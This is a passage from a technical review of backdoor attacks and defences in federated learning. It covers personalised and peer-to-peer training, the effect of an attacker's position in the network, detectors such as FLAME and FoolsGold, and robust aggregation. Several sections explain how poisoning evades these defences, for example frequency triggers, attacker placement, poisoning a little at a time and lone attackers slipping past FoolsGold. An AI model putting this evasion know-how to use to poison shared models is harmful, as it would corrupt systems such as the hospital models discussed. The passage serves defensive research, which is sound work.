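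Keeping each participant's final layer private should block a backdoor that depends on both the shared feature layers and the final layer. Suppose a patch on a picture of a truck activates an otherwise unused feature, and the attacker's final layer gives that feature a weight of 5 for "bird", against a score of 3 for "truck". The attacker's model classifies the picture as a bird. The honest participants receive the poisoned feature layers, but their own final layers give the unused feature no weight because nothing in their training data activates it. Their scores are 3 for "truck" and 0 for "bird", so their models still classify the picture as a truck.

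This protection fails if the poisoned feature layers give an image of a truck with the trigger patch the same features as a bird. An honest participant's final layer will classify the image as a bird because it correctly associates those features with birds. Dai and Li's attack does this, although it was designed to make the backdoor survive further training by honest participants.

In experiments, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* that sharing only part of the model made it considerably more resistant to backdoors, while methods that share the full model gave no such protection. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) attributes this resistance to differences between the attacker's final layer and those of honest participants, which arise from differing data and grow with poisoning. The paper's attack, BapFL, works around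 those differences and remained a significant threat under the best of six defences. However, BapFL requires changing the local training as well as the data, so someone who can only alter a hospital's records could not carry it out.

*Lurking in the shadows* (2024) reports high attack success against ten personalised federated learning methods. Eight of them share the full model, and two share only part of it. The attack makes learning the backdoor resemble learning the main task, so local training is less likely to undo it. The tests used several attackers working together, so they don't show what a single attacker could achieve.

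Recent papers still disagree about how well partial sharing and personal models protect against backdoors. *FL-PLAS* (2025) uses partial sharing as a defence for systems where a high proportion of participants are malicious, and *BDPFL* (2025) defends personal models with distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. *DCInject* (2026) accepts that personalisation can weaken patches but presents a trigger that survives it, made by changing an image's frequency components (its coarse and fine patterns of brightness). Partial sharing therefore looks worthwhile against simple poisoned records but unreliable against an attacker who designs the attack to get around it.

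Fine-tuning instead relies on the model forgetting the backdoor as it trains on local data. If the label flips at a strength of 0.44, as in the green-car example, a participant that receives a backdoor of strength 0.9 would have to reduce it to below 0.44. This takes seven passes through the local data if each pass removes 10% of the remaining strength, and about 35 if each removes 2%.

A participant with little data will probably be among the slowest. With batches of 20 images, someone with 500 images takes 25 training steps per pass, compared with one step for someone with 20 images. More passes only partly compensate, because once the model fits those 20 images, almost no error remains and training stops changing the parameters. The shared model may well classify most of those images correctly from the start.

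Label skew makes this worse. At α = 0.1, a participant with 20 images would have about 13 from one class, four from another, and on average less than one from the seven rarest classes combined. Heavy fine-tuning on such a set may teach the model to give nearly every image the most common label. Attack success would then fall, but so would accuracy on the other classes. If the most common label were the attacker's target, measured success would rise even if the trigger had no effect.

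A participant with little data can erase a backdoor through personalisation only if its few images contradict the backdoor. If the backdoor makes the model misclassify green cars, five correctly labelled green cars could do more to remove it than hundreds of cat images. This limits personalisation as a defence, since participants with little data have the most to gain from a shared model. Reporting attack success separately for participants with 10, 100 and 1,000 local examples would test this.

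### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer or decentralised training, each participant exchanges models only with its neighbours in a network. In each round, every participant trains its own model, sends it to its neighbours and averages it with the models it receives. Because there is no single shared model, a backdoor can be strong in one participant's model and absent from another's.

Suppose seven participants form a ring and one, the attacker, ignores incoming models and always sends a fully backdoored model, with strength 1. Each honest participant averages its own model equally with its two neighbours' models, then trains, which removes a tenth of the backdoor's strength. In the first round, each of the attacker's two neighbours reaches 0.9 × (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.30, and the other honest participants stay at zero. The last column gives the strength in all six honest models if a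 server averaged the seven models instead.

| Rounds | One step away | Two steps away | Three steps away | With a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Long run | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

On the ring, the backdoor travels one step per round and weakens along the way. At the same threshold of 0.44, the attack eventually succeeds at all six honest participants with a server, but only at the attacker's two direct neighbours on the ring, who are slightly worse off than with a server. The ring no longer protects the more distant participants if honest training removes 2% of the backdoor per round instead of 10%. The long-run strengths at one, two and three steps from the attacker are then 0.86, 0.77 and 0.72, all above the threshold.

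Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, use a similar model for networks of any shape. If an attacker adds strength u in every round and honest training removes a fraction λ, they show that the strength at a participant d steps away after t rounds is at most

u · (1 − λ)ᵈ · [1 + (1 − λ) + … + (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻ᵈ]

and zero before round d. The bound is cautious because it counts the forgetting along the way but not the dilution by averaging. At λ = 0.1 it falls by 10% per step, whereas on a long ring the long-run strength falls by about 43%. In their experiments, attack success rose smoothly with the spread of the backdoor in transformers but jumped abruptly in convolutional networks, which fits the idea of a threshold.

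In *DBA-DFL*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had one of five participants train its model to label a picture of a shark "ship", then tracked how the other four models classified the same picture. The further a participant was from the attacker, the less its results resembled the attacker's.

A better-connected network gives less protection. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, tested one attacker in a network of 16 participants with skewed CIFAR-10 data. Attack success eventually exceeded 80% at the attacker's direct neighbours and 60% on average over all honest participants. If everyone had three neighbours, as in their main tests, the twelve honest participants not directly connected to the attacker averaged roughly 55%. This is one of the clearer demonstrations of what a lone participant can do, although the attackers also ignore the models they receive, which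 goes beyond poisoning data.

Neighbours can also protect one another. Biswas and colleagues propose that each participant try to reconstruct a trigger from a suspicious model and compare it with those found by the sender's other neighbours. A real trigger should look similar to all of them, unlike false alarms caused by differing data. With two attackers and α = 0.25, this lowered average attack success from 78% to 7%. The method needs several honest neighbours around each participant, so it is poorly suited to a ring, where each participant has only two neighbours.

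### The attacker's place in the network

A lone attacker's position makes no difference on a ring, but it can matter in most networks, which are less regular. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) ran 30 rounds of training with five attackers among 50 participants. The attackers put a white square on 20% of their digit images and otherwise used the same training settings as everyone else, so this was close to pure data poisoning. The table shows average attack success when the attackers were placed at random, in the positions with the most links, and where a calculation predicted honest participants would be most exposed.

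| Network | Random | Most links | Greatest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 17.0% | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 19.7% | 49.6% | 59.5% |
| Links only between nearby participants | 32.3% | 29.3% | 48.9% |
| Small groups joined in a ring | 38.6% | 37.0% | 44.0% |

Some of these gains come from spreading the five attackers out, which a lone attacker cannot do. For a single attacker k among n participants, their exposure measure over T rounds simplifies to

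[1 / (n − 1)] · Σₜ (1 − (Wᵗ)ₖₖ), summed from t = 1 to T

W is the table of weights that participants give one another's models, and (Wᵗ)ₖₖ is the share of the attacker's influence that remains with or has returned to the attacker after t rounds. The rest has reached honest participants, so the attacker benefits from a position in the network where its influence spreads to others quickly.

If a hub is linked to ten participants who have no other links, the weighting rule that Gabrielli and Tolomei use gives every link a weight of 1/11. The hub passes on 10/11 of its influence in the first round, while a participant at the edge passes on only 1/11. The edge participant's cumulative exposure is 10% of the hub's after one round, 39% after ten and 69% after thirty. So a central position mostly makes the spread faster, at least if honest training removes little of the backdoor.

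*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* placed three attackers among 60 participants and had them enlarge their updates tenfold. When the models' accuracy was in the low 90s, well-connected attackers were about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the attack was highly successful wherever the attackers were placed. The large gaps after 30 rounds in the table might therefore have narrowed with more training.

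The attackers' positions in a peer network can also make a defence look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated a published test on a ring of 20 participants, four of them malicious, in which each participant accepted only models close to its own. Moving the attackers elsewhere on the ring raised the average attack success rate from 16.0% to 82.4%. When four attackers sit side by side, honest participants can be up to eight steps from the nearest attacker, but when the attackers are evenly spaced, the maximum is two.

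Where the honest data sit in the network may matter as much. In the ring of seven, suppose that only two honest participants hold examples that correct the backdoor, and that each removes half of it per round while the others remove nothing. If those two are the attacker's direct neighbours, the backdoor's long-run strength is 0.25 at every honest participant. If they are the two furthest from the attacker, the strength is 0.70 one step from the attacker, 0.40 two steps away and 0.10 three steps away, so the data mainly protect their owners. Gabrielli and Tolomei's main tests distributed the images evenly, so they cannot show how often real differences between participants' data produce either pattern.

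## Telling a poisoned update from an unusual one

A server that identifies a poisoned update can leave it out of the average, which keeps the backdoor from reaching the other participants. Software called a detector examines the updates in each round and selects which to exclude. It can fail by missing the attacker or by excluding an honest participant with unusual data, such as the only hospital in the group that treats a rare disease.

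If only one hospital has cases of a disease and the detector drops its update in every round, the shared model never learns to recognise that disease. Wrong exclusions also strengthen an attacker who gets through. With nine honest participants and one attacker, a detector that drops four of the honest ones and keeps the attacker raises the attacker's share of the average from 10% to 17%. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) tested several older defences and found that some made a backdoor more successful than it was with no defence, because they excluded honest participants.

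The detection rate is the share of poisoned updates that a detector excludes, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest updates that it excludes. Many papers also report precision, the share of excluded updates that are poisoned, which depends heavily on the number of attackers. Suppose a detector excludes 95% of poisoned updates and 10% of honest ones. If 300 of 1,000 updates are poisoned, it excludes 285 poisoned and 70 honest updates, so its precision is about 80%. If only one participant in 100 is malicious, about ten of the 1,000 updates are poisoned, and the same detector excludes nine or ten of them along with 99 honest ones. Its precision is then below 10%, and a consortium that investigated every flagged hospital would mostly investigate honest ones.

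Nguyen and colleagues use "true positive rate" to mean precision, so their figures are not comparable with the detection rates below. In one of their tests, 40 of the 100 participants were malicious, and a value of 95.2% means that the detector excluded all 40 and two honest participants.

Making a detector more sensitive usually means it misses fewer poisoned updates but flags more honest ones. For example, a detector called Scope raises every entry of a normalised update to a fixed power. With a power of 2, entries of 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.25 and 0.01, so the larger entry is 25 times the smaller one instead of five times. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAROS* that a high power can make honest updates look malicious when participants' data differ, while a low one can miss a careful attacker. Their version lowers the power when the updates are widely spread, which protects unusual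 honest participants but presumably also an attacker among them.

### Four detectors and their assumptions

FLAME, the detector that Nguyen and colleagues propose, combines a filter with two further safeguards.

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of local models by the cosine distance, 1 − (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) / (‖Wᵢ‖ ‖Wⱼ‖). This is 0 for models that point in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones.
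2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for a dense group with more than half of the participants, which means at least six out of ten. The server excludes everyone outside it.
3. The server finds the median length of all the updates, including the excluded ones, and shortens any longer update in the group to that length.
4. It averages the group's updates and adds random noise to the result, in proportion to the median length.

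The filter assumes that most participants are honest and that their updates resemble one another more than they resemble a poisoned one. The noise is meant to counter poisoned updates that the filter misses. In one test, 80 of 200 participants were malicious and each poisoned a different share of its data, so their updates filled the range between honest and heavily poisoned ones. The filter alone caught none of them and the attack always succeeded, but the full procedure reduced its success rate to zero.

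Enlarging an update does not change its direction, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that it therefore does not help an attacker pass the filter. However, their published algorithm compares whole models, and the direction of a whole model does change when the update is enlarged.

Unlike FLAME, which looks for updates that differ too much from the rest, FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) presents it as a defense against an attacker who joins under many false identities, known as sybils.

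1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two of these totals, concentrating on the final-layer parameters that most affect the model's answers.
3. If a participant resembles another one that looks more suspicious, the server reduces the similarity score between them, so that an honest participant does not suffer for a chance resemblance.
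4. Each participant receives a weight α equal to 1 minus its highest remaining similarity to anyone else. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
5. It replaces each weight with ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5, cutting off the result at 0 and 1. Weights below about 0.38 become 0 and those above 0.62 become 1.

In FoolsGold, two sybils with a similarity of 0.98 start with a weight of 0.02 and lose all influence, while an honest participant whose highest similarity is 0.2 keeps its full weight. The method assumes that honest updates are more varied than malicious ones and that there are at least two attackers, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. Fung and colleagues say that FoolsGold cannot distinguish a single attacker from an honest participant, and it performed worst in their tests when there was only one attacker. On records of network traffic, it penalised an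 honest participant for apparent collusion with the attacker. Two hospitals with the same speciality might look like accomplices in the same way.

A server running *FLTrust* (2020) has its own small, clean set of examples, called the root dataset. In each round, the server computes its own update from these examples, compares its direction with that of each participant's update, and gives the most weight to the closest ones. This method doesn't rely on most participants being honest or on there being several attackers, so it looks well suited to a single poisoned source. However, it assumes that honest updates resemble the one computed from the root dataset.

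Suppose a model has three parameters. Cat pictures train the first, dog pictures train the second, and only the backdoor uses the third. An honest participant with cat pictures sends (1, 0, 0), an honest participant with dog pictures sends (0, 1, 0), and an attacker with cat pictures sends (1, 0, 0.5). If the root data contain both animals equally, the server's own update points along (1, 1, 0), and its cosine similarities to the three updates are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.63. If the root data contain only cats, the similarities are 1, 0 and 0.89. The attacker then keeps most of its influence, while the honest participant with dog pictures loses all of its influence.

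Dao and colleagues object that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. But a group of hospitals could give the server a few hundred scans from patients who have consented. Finding scans that represent every hospital's patients seems harder.

FLDetector checks whether a participant's updates are consistent over time. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the server predicts each update from the participant's previous one:

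predicted update = previous update + Ĥ · (Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁)

Gₜ − Gₜ₋₁ is the change in the shared model since the last round, and Ĥ is an estimate of how updates respond to such changes. If a participant last returned a change of 0.10 in some parameter, the shared value has since risen by 0.02, and Ĥ is −0.5, the server predicts 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.09. It treats a participant as suspect if their updates repeatedly differ from the predictions. The server uses the same Ĥ for everyone, so it assumes that all honest updates respond alike.

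The relation behind the formula holds for ordinary training on a fixed set of examples, whether or not their labels are correct. A hospital that follows the protocol but trains on tampered records should therefore send consistent updates, so FLDetector is unlikely to flag it. The method also needs a recent history of a participant's updates, which the server does not have for a phone it selects once in 800 rounds.

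### What secure aggregation hides

All four methods require the server to see each participant's update. Updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

A simple version uses random numbers that cancel out in the sum. The three hospitals have changes of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. The first two agree on the random number 0.70, which the first adds to its change and the second subtracts. Likewise, the first adds −0.40 and the third subtracts it, and the second adds 0.30 and the third subtracts it. The server receives 0.50, −0.50 and 0.15, which reveal nothing about any one hospital's change but add up to the correct sum, 0.15.

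Under secure aggregation, the server can no longer measure the angle between two updates, keep a history for each participant or compare an update with its own. This rules out FLAME, FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLDetector in their ordinary form. Fung and colleagues assume that the system does not use secure aggregation, and Dao and colleagues also give the server full access to individual updates in their tests. For FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues propose that several parties jointly compare encrypted updates without any of them seeing an update.

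Two other detectors, CrowdGuard and FLShield, can send each participant's local model to other participants, who test it on their own data. This conflicts with secure aggregation even more directly, because it reveals individual models to competitors or strangers as well as to the server.

### Nine detectors under different kinds of skew

Ye and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of detectors on differing data, with nine methods and six datasets. Of 100 participants, 30 were malicious, and the server drew 25 per round, so a typical round included seven or eight attackers. The attackers poisoned a fifth of their data with the divided trigger of Xie and colleagues. Ye and colleagues chose this fairly simple attack because they expected a detector that fails against it to fail against more advanced attacks too.

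They counted a defence as successful if it kept the attack success rate below 20% and reduced main-task accuracy by no more than 3% compared with plain averaging. By this standard, a backdoor that works on one triggered image in six counts as defeated. The table summarises the results they describe, mainly for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Angles between participants | Mostly successful, but 91.87% attack success at α = 0.1 |
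| FreqFed | Distances between updates converted into frequencies | Mostly successful, but 93.45% at α = 0.1 |
| FLDetector | Consistency over time | Mostly successful, but 96.3% at α = 0.1 |
| FLShield | Errors of local models on each class | Mostly successful, but over 93% at α = 0.1 or with two classes each |
| FoolsGold | Similarity in the final layer | Successful with added noise or unequal amounts of data, over 92% under label skew |
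| CrowdGuard | Internal activations of local models | Successful only with added noise, over 90% under label or quantity skew |
| FL-Defender | Distances in the final layer | Over 95% under label skew, unsuccessful with noise or unequal amounts |
| FLTrust | Distance from the server's own update | Over 92% overall, catching about half of the attackers |
| Multi-metrics | Several distances, added up | Usually over 90% |

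Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by how many attackers it caught. FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can act, and by then the backdoor was already well established.

Label skew weakened detection the most, because it spreads the honest updates so widely that the poisoned ones no longer fall outside them. Skew also breaks detectors that rely on a local model's behaviour. A participant with mostly cat pictures produces a model that tends to predict "cat", which looks much like a backdoored model that tends to predict "bird".

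When Ye and colleagues simulated feature skew by adding different amounts of noise to participants' images, the results were almost the same as with evenly distributed data. Most detectors also succeeded on FEMNIST, but each participant probably held several people's handwriting, which would have evened out much of the variation between participants.

Quantity skew weakened FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard, although FLAME still passed on CIFAR-10. When a participant has very few images, an honest one can produce an erratic model that looks malicious, while the backdoor hardly changes a malicious one's update, so it looks honest.

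Ye and colleagues increased label skew in steps to find where the better detectors fail. On CIFAR-10, FLAME stopped working when α fell below 0.4 and when each participant held a single class, but it still worked when each held two. This is odd because participants with two equal classes differ more from the overall mixture than participants at α = 0.1 do. On the measure of class proportions that runs from 0 to 2, the two-class participants score 1.6, compared with an average of about 1.4 at α = 0.1.

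FLAME's failure at α = 0.1 may have as much to do with unequal participants as with label skew itself. The Dirichlet split also gives participants different amounts of data and makes some class mixtures far more extreme than others. In the two-class split, every participant was about equally unusual, and the images of each class were divided evenly.

The detectors also failed on harder tasks. On CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images, they failed in almost every setting, and FLShield failed even on evenly distributed data. On CIFAR-10, the detectors failed more often when Ye and colleagues used larger networks. On the loan applications, divided by state, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded. Both examine the final layer, where label skew did not obscure the backdoor because the proportions of loan outcomes were similar in every state. The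 detectors that did best on photographs all failed on the loan data, which was the only data in the comparison with a natural mixture of different kinds of skew.

Detection was easier when attackers trained longer or poisoned more of their data. When each participant held two classes of data, FLAME failed if malicious participants made one pass through their data and succeeded if they made three, six or nine. In the same setting, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data and succeeded at 40%. An attacker who poisons a little at a time is thus harder to catch, and so is a hospital with a few tampered records and an ordinary training schedule.

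Nguyen and colleagues had already found that FLAME's filter misses poisoned updates under very strong label skew. In their test, the added noise still kept attack success at 0% and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, but they measured this in a single round near the end of training. Ye and colleagues' attackers kept sending poisoned updates, and the noise evidently could not offset them at α = 0.1.

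### About one attacker per round

The BackFed tests are closer to the single-attacker case, since on average about one of the ten participants in a round was malicious. The table shows Dao and colleagues' results for a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5. They measured precision and detection only in rounds with at least one attacker.

| Detector | Precision | Poisoned updates caught | Attack success |
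|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | – | – | 58.2% |
| FLAME | 4.1% | 11.5% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 6.7% | 10.4% | 68.2% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3% | 36.2% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7% | 66.6% | 81.6% |
| FLDetector | 40.0% | 20.0% | 51.9% |

FLAME caught fewer attackers than random guessing would have. In rounds with an attacker, an average of about 1.5 of the ten participants were malicious. Judging by its precision and detection rate, FLAME excluded about four participants per round. Excluding four at random would have caught 40% of the attackers, but FLAME caught 11.5%. Because it removed mostly honest updates, it raised the poisoned share of the average from about 15% to 23%, which helps to explain why the attack worked better against FLAME than against plain averaging.

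Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, has by far the best results, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know. BackdoorIndicator caught two thirds of the attackers, largely because it flagged almost everyone. Its false-positive rate was 99.1% in rounds without an attacker, and its main-task accuracy was the lowest of the six. FLDetector had exactly the same precision and detection rate for all five triggers that Dao and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, which suggests that its decisions depended little on the poisoning.

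The ranking changed on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where the server drew 30 writers, about three of them malicious. DeepSight caught 93.7% of the fixed-patch attackers, FLAME 69.4% and Multi-Krum only 26.3%. On both datasets, FLAME caught just 7% of the attackers who used rare inputs.

Dao and colleagues write that optimised triggers defeat all the detectors, but some of the evidence shows the strength of the triggers rather than a failure of detection. In the attack that trains a network to generate its trigger, Multi-Krum caught 81.8% of the poisoned updates, nearly the same proportion as for the fixed patch, but the trigger still worked every time. Triggers of this kind can fool a model that nobody has poisoned, so excluding updates cannot fully stop them.

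At α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, FLAME caught most attackers in Ye and colleagues' tests but almost none in Dao and colleagues' tests. The type of trigger explains only part of this difference. When Dao and colleagues also used a divided trigger, FLAME's detection rate rose to 35.6%, which is still no better than guessing.

The stage of training may matter more. Dao and colleagues attacked a model that was already trained and had gone through 300 further clean rounds with the defence switched on. They describe the poisoned models as only subtly different from the shared one, while honest updates point in many directions by that stage. Because FLAME's algorithm compares whole models, it would place the poisoned ones near the centre of the group and the more unusual honest ones further out, which could produce a detection rate below chance. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the attack seems to have started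 in the first rounds, when honest participants still have many of the same things to learn.

The number of attackers may also matter, since seven or eight can pull the shared model towards the backdoor much faster than one, and every later update starts from that model. Software is another possible cause, as Dao and colleagues warn that the clustering step is sensitive to its settings and that errors in their own implementation could cause honest updates to be misclassified. Running one version of FLAME with one, four and eight attackers, from both a new and a fully trained model, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

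### The argument that detection must fail

Ye and colleagues conclude that any detector of this kind fails once participants' data differ enough. Their argument is clearest when each honest participant holds only one class, as with a face recogniser trained on phones that each contain only their owner's face.

1. The server sees updates but neither the examples nor their true labels.
2. Each honest participant trains the model to give one label to images that nobody else has.
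3. An attacker with rare images and one wrong label trains the model to do the same kind of thing.
4. No other participant has the images that would show which label is wrong.
5. An honest update and a poisoned one can therefore look alike, and the server has no basis for excluding one and keeping the other.

Fung and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment that used wrong labels but no trigger. Ten honest participants each held images of one digit, and a single attacker held images of the digit 1 labelled "7". Without a defence, the shared model classified 35.9% of the ones as sevens. The server received one update supporting the label "1" for such images and another supporting "7", and it had no independent information about which was right.

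The conclusion can be put more exactly. Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and poisoned updates, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any rule that judges one update at a time,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

When d = 0, the rule excludes honest and poisoned updates equally often. When d = 0.3, a rule that catches 90% of the poisoned updates also excludes at least 60% of the honest ones.

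The first premise fails if the server has root data that cover the disputed images. The fourth premise is often too strong, because honest participants may hold similar images with the correct label, and their updates will then partly conflict with the attacker's. The argument shows that detection can be impossible in an extreme case, and the experiments show that several detectors fail in much less extreme cases. Neither proves that every possible detector must fail at moderate levels of skew.

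Ye and colleagues tested the one-class case on CIFAR-10 with the rare-input attack. FLDetector and FLShield mistook malicious participants for honest ones and honest ones for malicious, because the malicious participants appeared more consistent and more accurate. The attackers' updates all pushed the shared model in one direction while honest participants' updates pushed it in ten, so the model learned best from the attackers.

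FoolsGold's success seems to contradict the argument, but it succeeded because it compares participants with one another. Each malicious update may have looked like an honest one, but each round included several, all trained on similar images, while the honest updates all differed from one another. Ye and colleagues note that attackers could evade FoolsGold by adding random noise to their updates.

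A lone attacker would not need to do that. Its update, like each honest participant's, resembles no other, so FoolsGold would give it full weight. The one defense that succeeded in the extreme case therefore offers no protection against a single poisoned hospital. The reversal in FLDetector and FLShield would probably be weaker with one attacker, because the shared model would not learn mainly from malicious updates, but Ye and colleagues did not test this.

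### A detector with fewer false alarms

In *FedSurrogate*, Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026) accept that existing detectors exclude too many honest participants. Their three-stage method aims to reduce both the number of these false alarms and the damage they do.

1. The server finds the five layers of the network in which participants' updates disagree most in direction, and clusters the participants on those layers alone. As in FLAME, the trusted group must contain more than half of them.
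2. It gives everyone a score for how well their deeper layers line up with the average update, and averages the scores over the rounds. It uses them to remove outliers from the trusted group and to readmit some suspects.
3. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five layers with those of the most similar trusted participant and includes the result at a weight of 0.3. Readmitted participants count at 0.7.

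A wrongly flagged hospital can therefore still contribute through its other layers, though at less than a third of its normal weight. The second stage is worth checking carefully before using the method, because according to the text, honest participants receive high scores, but the published algorithm readmits the suspects with low ones.

Abacha and colleagues used 20 participants, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. At α = 0.5, the method caught at least 98.8% of the attackers across four image datasets and three attacks, and attack success stayed below 2.1%. Its false-positive rate was 1.1–1.2% on digits and clothing, 5.2–9.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3–7.9% on CIFAR-100. An attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%. The rate also depends on a threshold that they tuned on CIFAR-10, where false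 positives ranged from 24.7% at the lowest setting to 3.7% at the one they chose.

FLAME caught nearly every attacker in the same tests, but its false-positive rate was 31–32% on all four datasets. That is close to the rate that would result if FLAME accepted only 11 of the 20 participants, the minimum it allows, and all 11 were honest, since it would then reject 5 of the 16 honest participants. On CIFAR-10, its main-task accuracy averaged 83.3%, compared with 87.7% for FedSurrogate and 90.1% for plain averaging, so it would have failed the accuracy part of Ye and colleagues' criterion.

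FLAME's high detection rate agrees with Ye and colleagues' results rather than those of Dao and colleagues. But in the FLAME test, malicious participants made five passes through their data while honest ones made two, and Ye and colleagues found that extra passes make attackers easier to catch. A hospital with tampered records would make two passes like everyone else, so it might be harder to detect.

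The results are good evidence against the claim that detectors must exclude a third of honest participants at moderate skew. They do not address the one-class argument, because Abacha and colleagues did not test label skew stronger than α = 0.5. They also did not test a lone attacker; the smallest malicious share they tried was 10%, or two of 20 participants. Their false positive rates are averages, which do not show who is wrongly accused. A rate of 9.1% among 16 honest participants means one or two wrong accusations per round, and it matters a great deal whether these fall on a different hospital each time or always on the one with the rare disease.

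## Combining updates so that no participant dominates

Even if a server cannot tell a hospital that sends poisoned updates from one with unusual data, it can limit how far either one moves the shared model. Robust aggregation does this by replacing the average with a rule that restricts the influence of any one update. Most of these rules come from research on Byzantine participants, which may send anything because of a fault, bad data or malice.

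Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a rule which adds up updates with fixed weights cannot tolerate even one Byzantine participant. With ten participants, one can choose an update that brings the total to any value, whatever the other nine send. Model replacement exploits the same weakness.

### Shortening long updates

With norm clipping, the server sets a maximum length M and shortens any longer update to that length:

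clipped Δₖ = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

‖Δₖ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update (3, 4) has length 5, so with M = 3 it becomes (1.8, 2.4), which points in the same direction but has length 3. An update of length 2 stays as it is.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set bound, on digits written by 3,383 people. Each round had 30 participants, including one attacker. The attacker knew the bound and trained a backdoored model whose update would stay within it even after being scaled up. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a bound of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise. At a bound of 3, the attacker could move the average by at most 3/30 = 0.1 per round.

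Clipping seems to work less well on text than on images. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping reduced backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without harming the main task, but left backdoor accuracy at 60–70% on three Reddit tasks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that bounds and noise strong enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

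The server can clip each update without comparing it with the others. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that participants could prove cryptographically that their updates are short enough, which would allow clipping alongside secure aggregation. They describe making such proofs efficient as an open research problem.

A hospital that trains normally on tampered records sends an update of ordinary length, so clipping hardly affects it. Clipping may have a larger effect on an honest hospital with unusual patients, because skewed data tends to produce longer updates. With a clipping limit of M = 3, for example, an honest update of length 6 loses half its influence.

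### The middle value of each parameter

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server lists the changes that participants sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if their number is even. For the trimmed mean, the server first removes a fraction β of the values at each end. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the formula for m participants as

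trimmed mean = [1 / ((1 − 2β) · m)] · (sum of the remaining values)

Suppose ten participants train a classifier, and one parameter matters only for recognising a rare class. Eight participants have no examples of that class and send 0. The other two are honest, have examples and send 1. The mean is 2/10 = 0.2, so the shared model begins to learn the class. If the updates are combined by median instead, the result is 0, because the fifth and sixth values in order are both 0. The model then learns nothing about the rare class in this round, or in any later round with the same pattern.

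If the two participants were attackers planting a backdoor, the numbers and the result would be the same. If they sent 100 each, the median would still be 0, but the mean would rise to 20. This resistance to extreme values is the reason for using the median, but the median equally suppresses anything that only a minority of participants know.

The median can also give a small poisoned change more influence than the mean does. Suppose nine honest participants send −0.4, −0.3 and so on up to +0.4, and an attacker sends +0.1. The mean is 0.01, but the two middle values are 0 and 0.1, so the median is 0.05. It would still be 0.05 if the attacker sent +100. An attacker therefore gains nothing by enlarging its update, but a hospital with tampered records may not need a large update to affect the result.

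### A central update

The geometric median applies the same idea to whole updates. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all of them:

v = the point that minimises Σₖ ‖v − Δₖ‖

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) proposed this rule, also known as RFA, with an approximate method to compute it.

1. Start from a guess for v, such as the average.
2. Give each update the weight 1 / max(ε, ‖v − Δₖ‖), where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.
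3. Replace v with the weighted average of the updates, and repeat.

In the rare-class example, the average is 0.2. Each 0 has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each 1 has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the next value is 2.5/42.5 ≈ 0.059. Two more steps give 0.015 and 0.004. *FedSECA* (2024) uses three steps in its experiments, which in this example would remove 98% of what the rare class contributed to the average.

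Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one participant's update and discards the rest. The server assumes that at most f of the n participants are bad and gives each update a score:

sᵢ = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ

Krum applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model. With ten participants and f = 1, each score covers the seven nearest neighbours. An update of 0 has seven identical neighbours, so it scores 0. An update from a participant with the rare class has one identical neighbour and six at distance 1, so it scores 6 and Krum never selects it.

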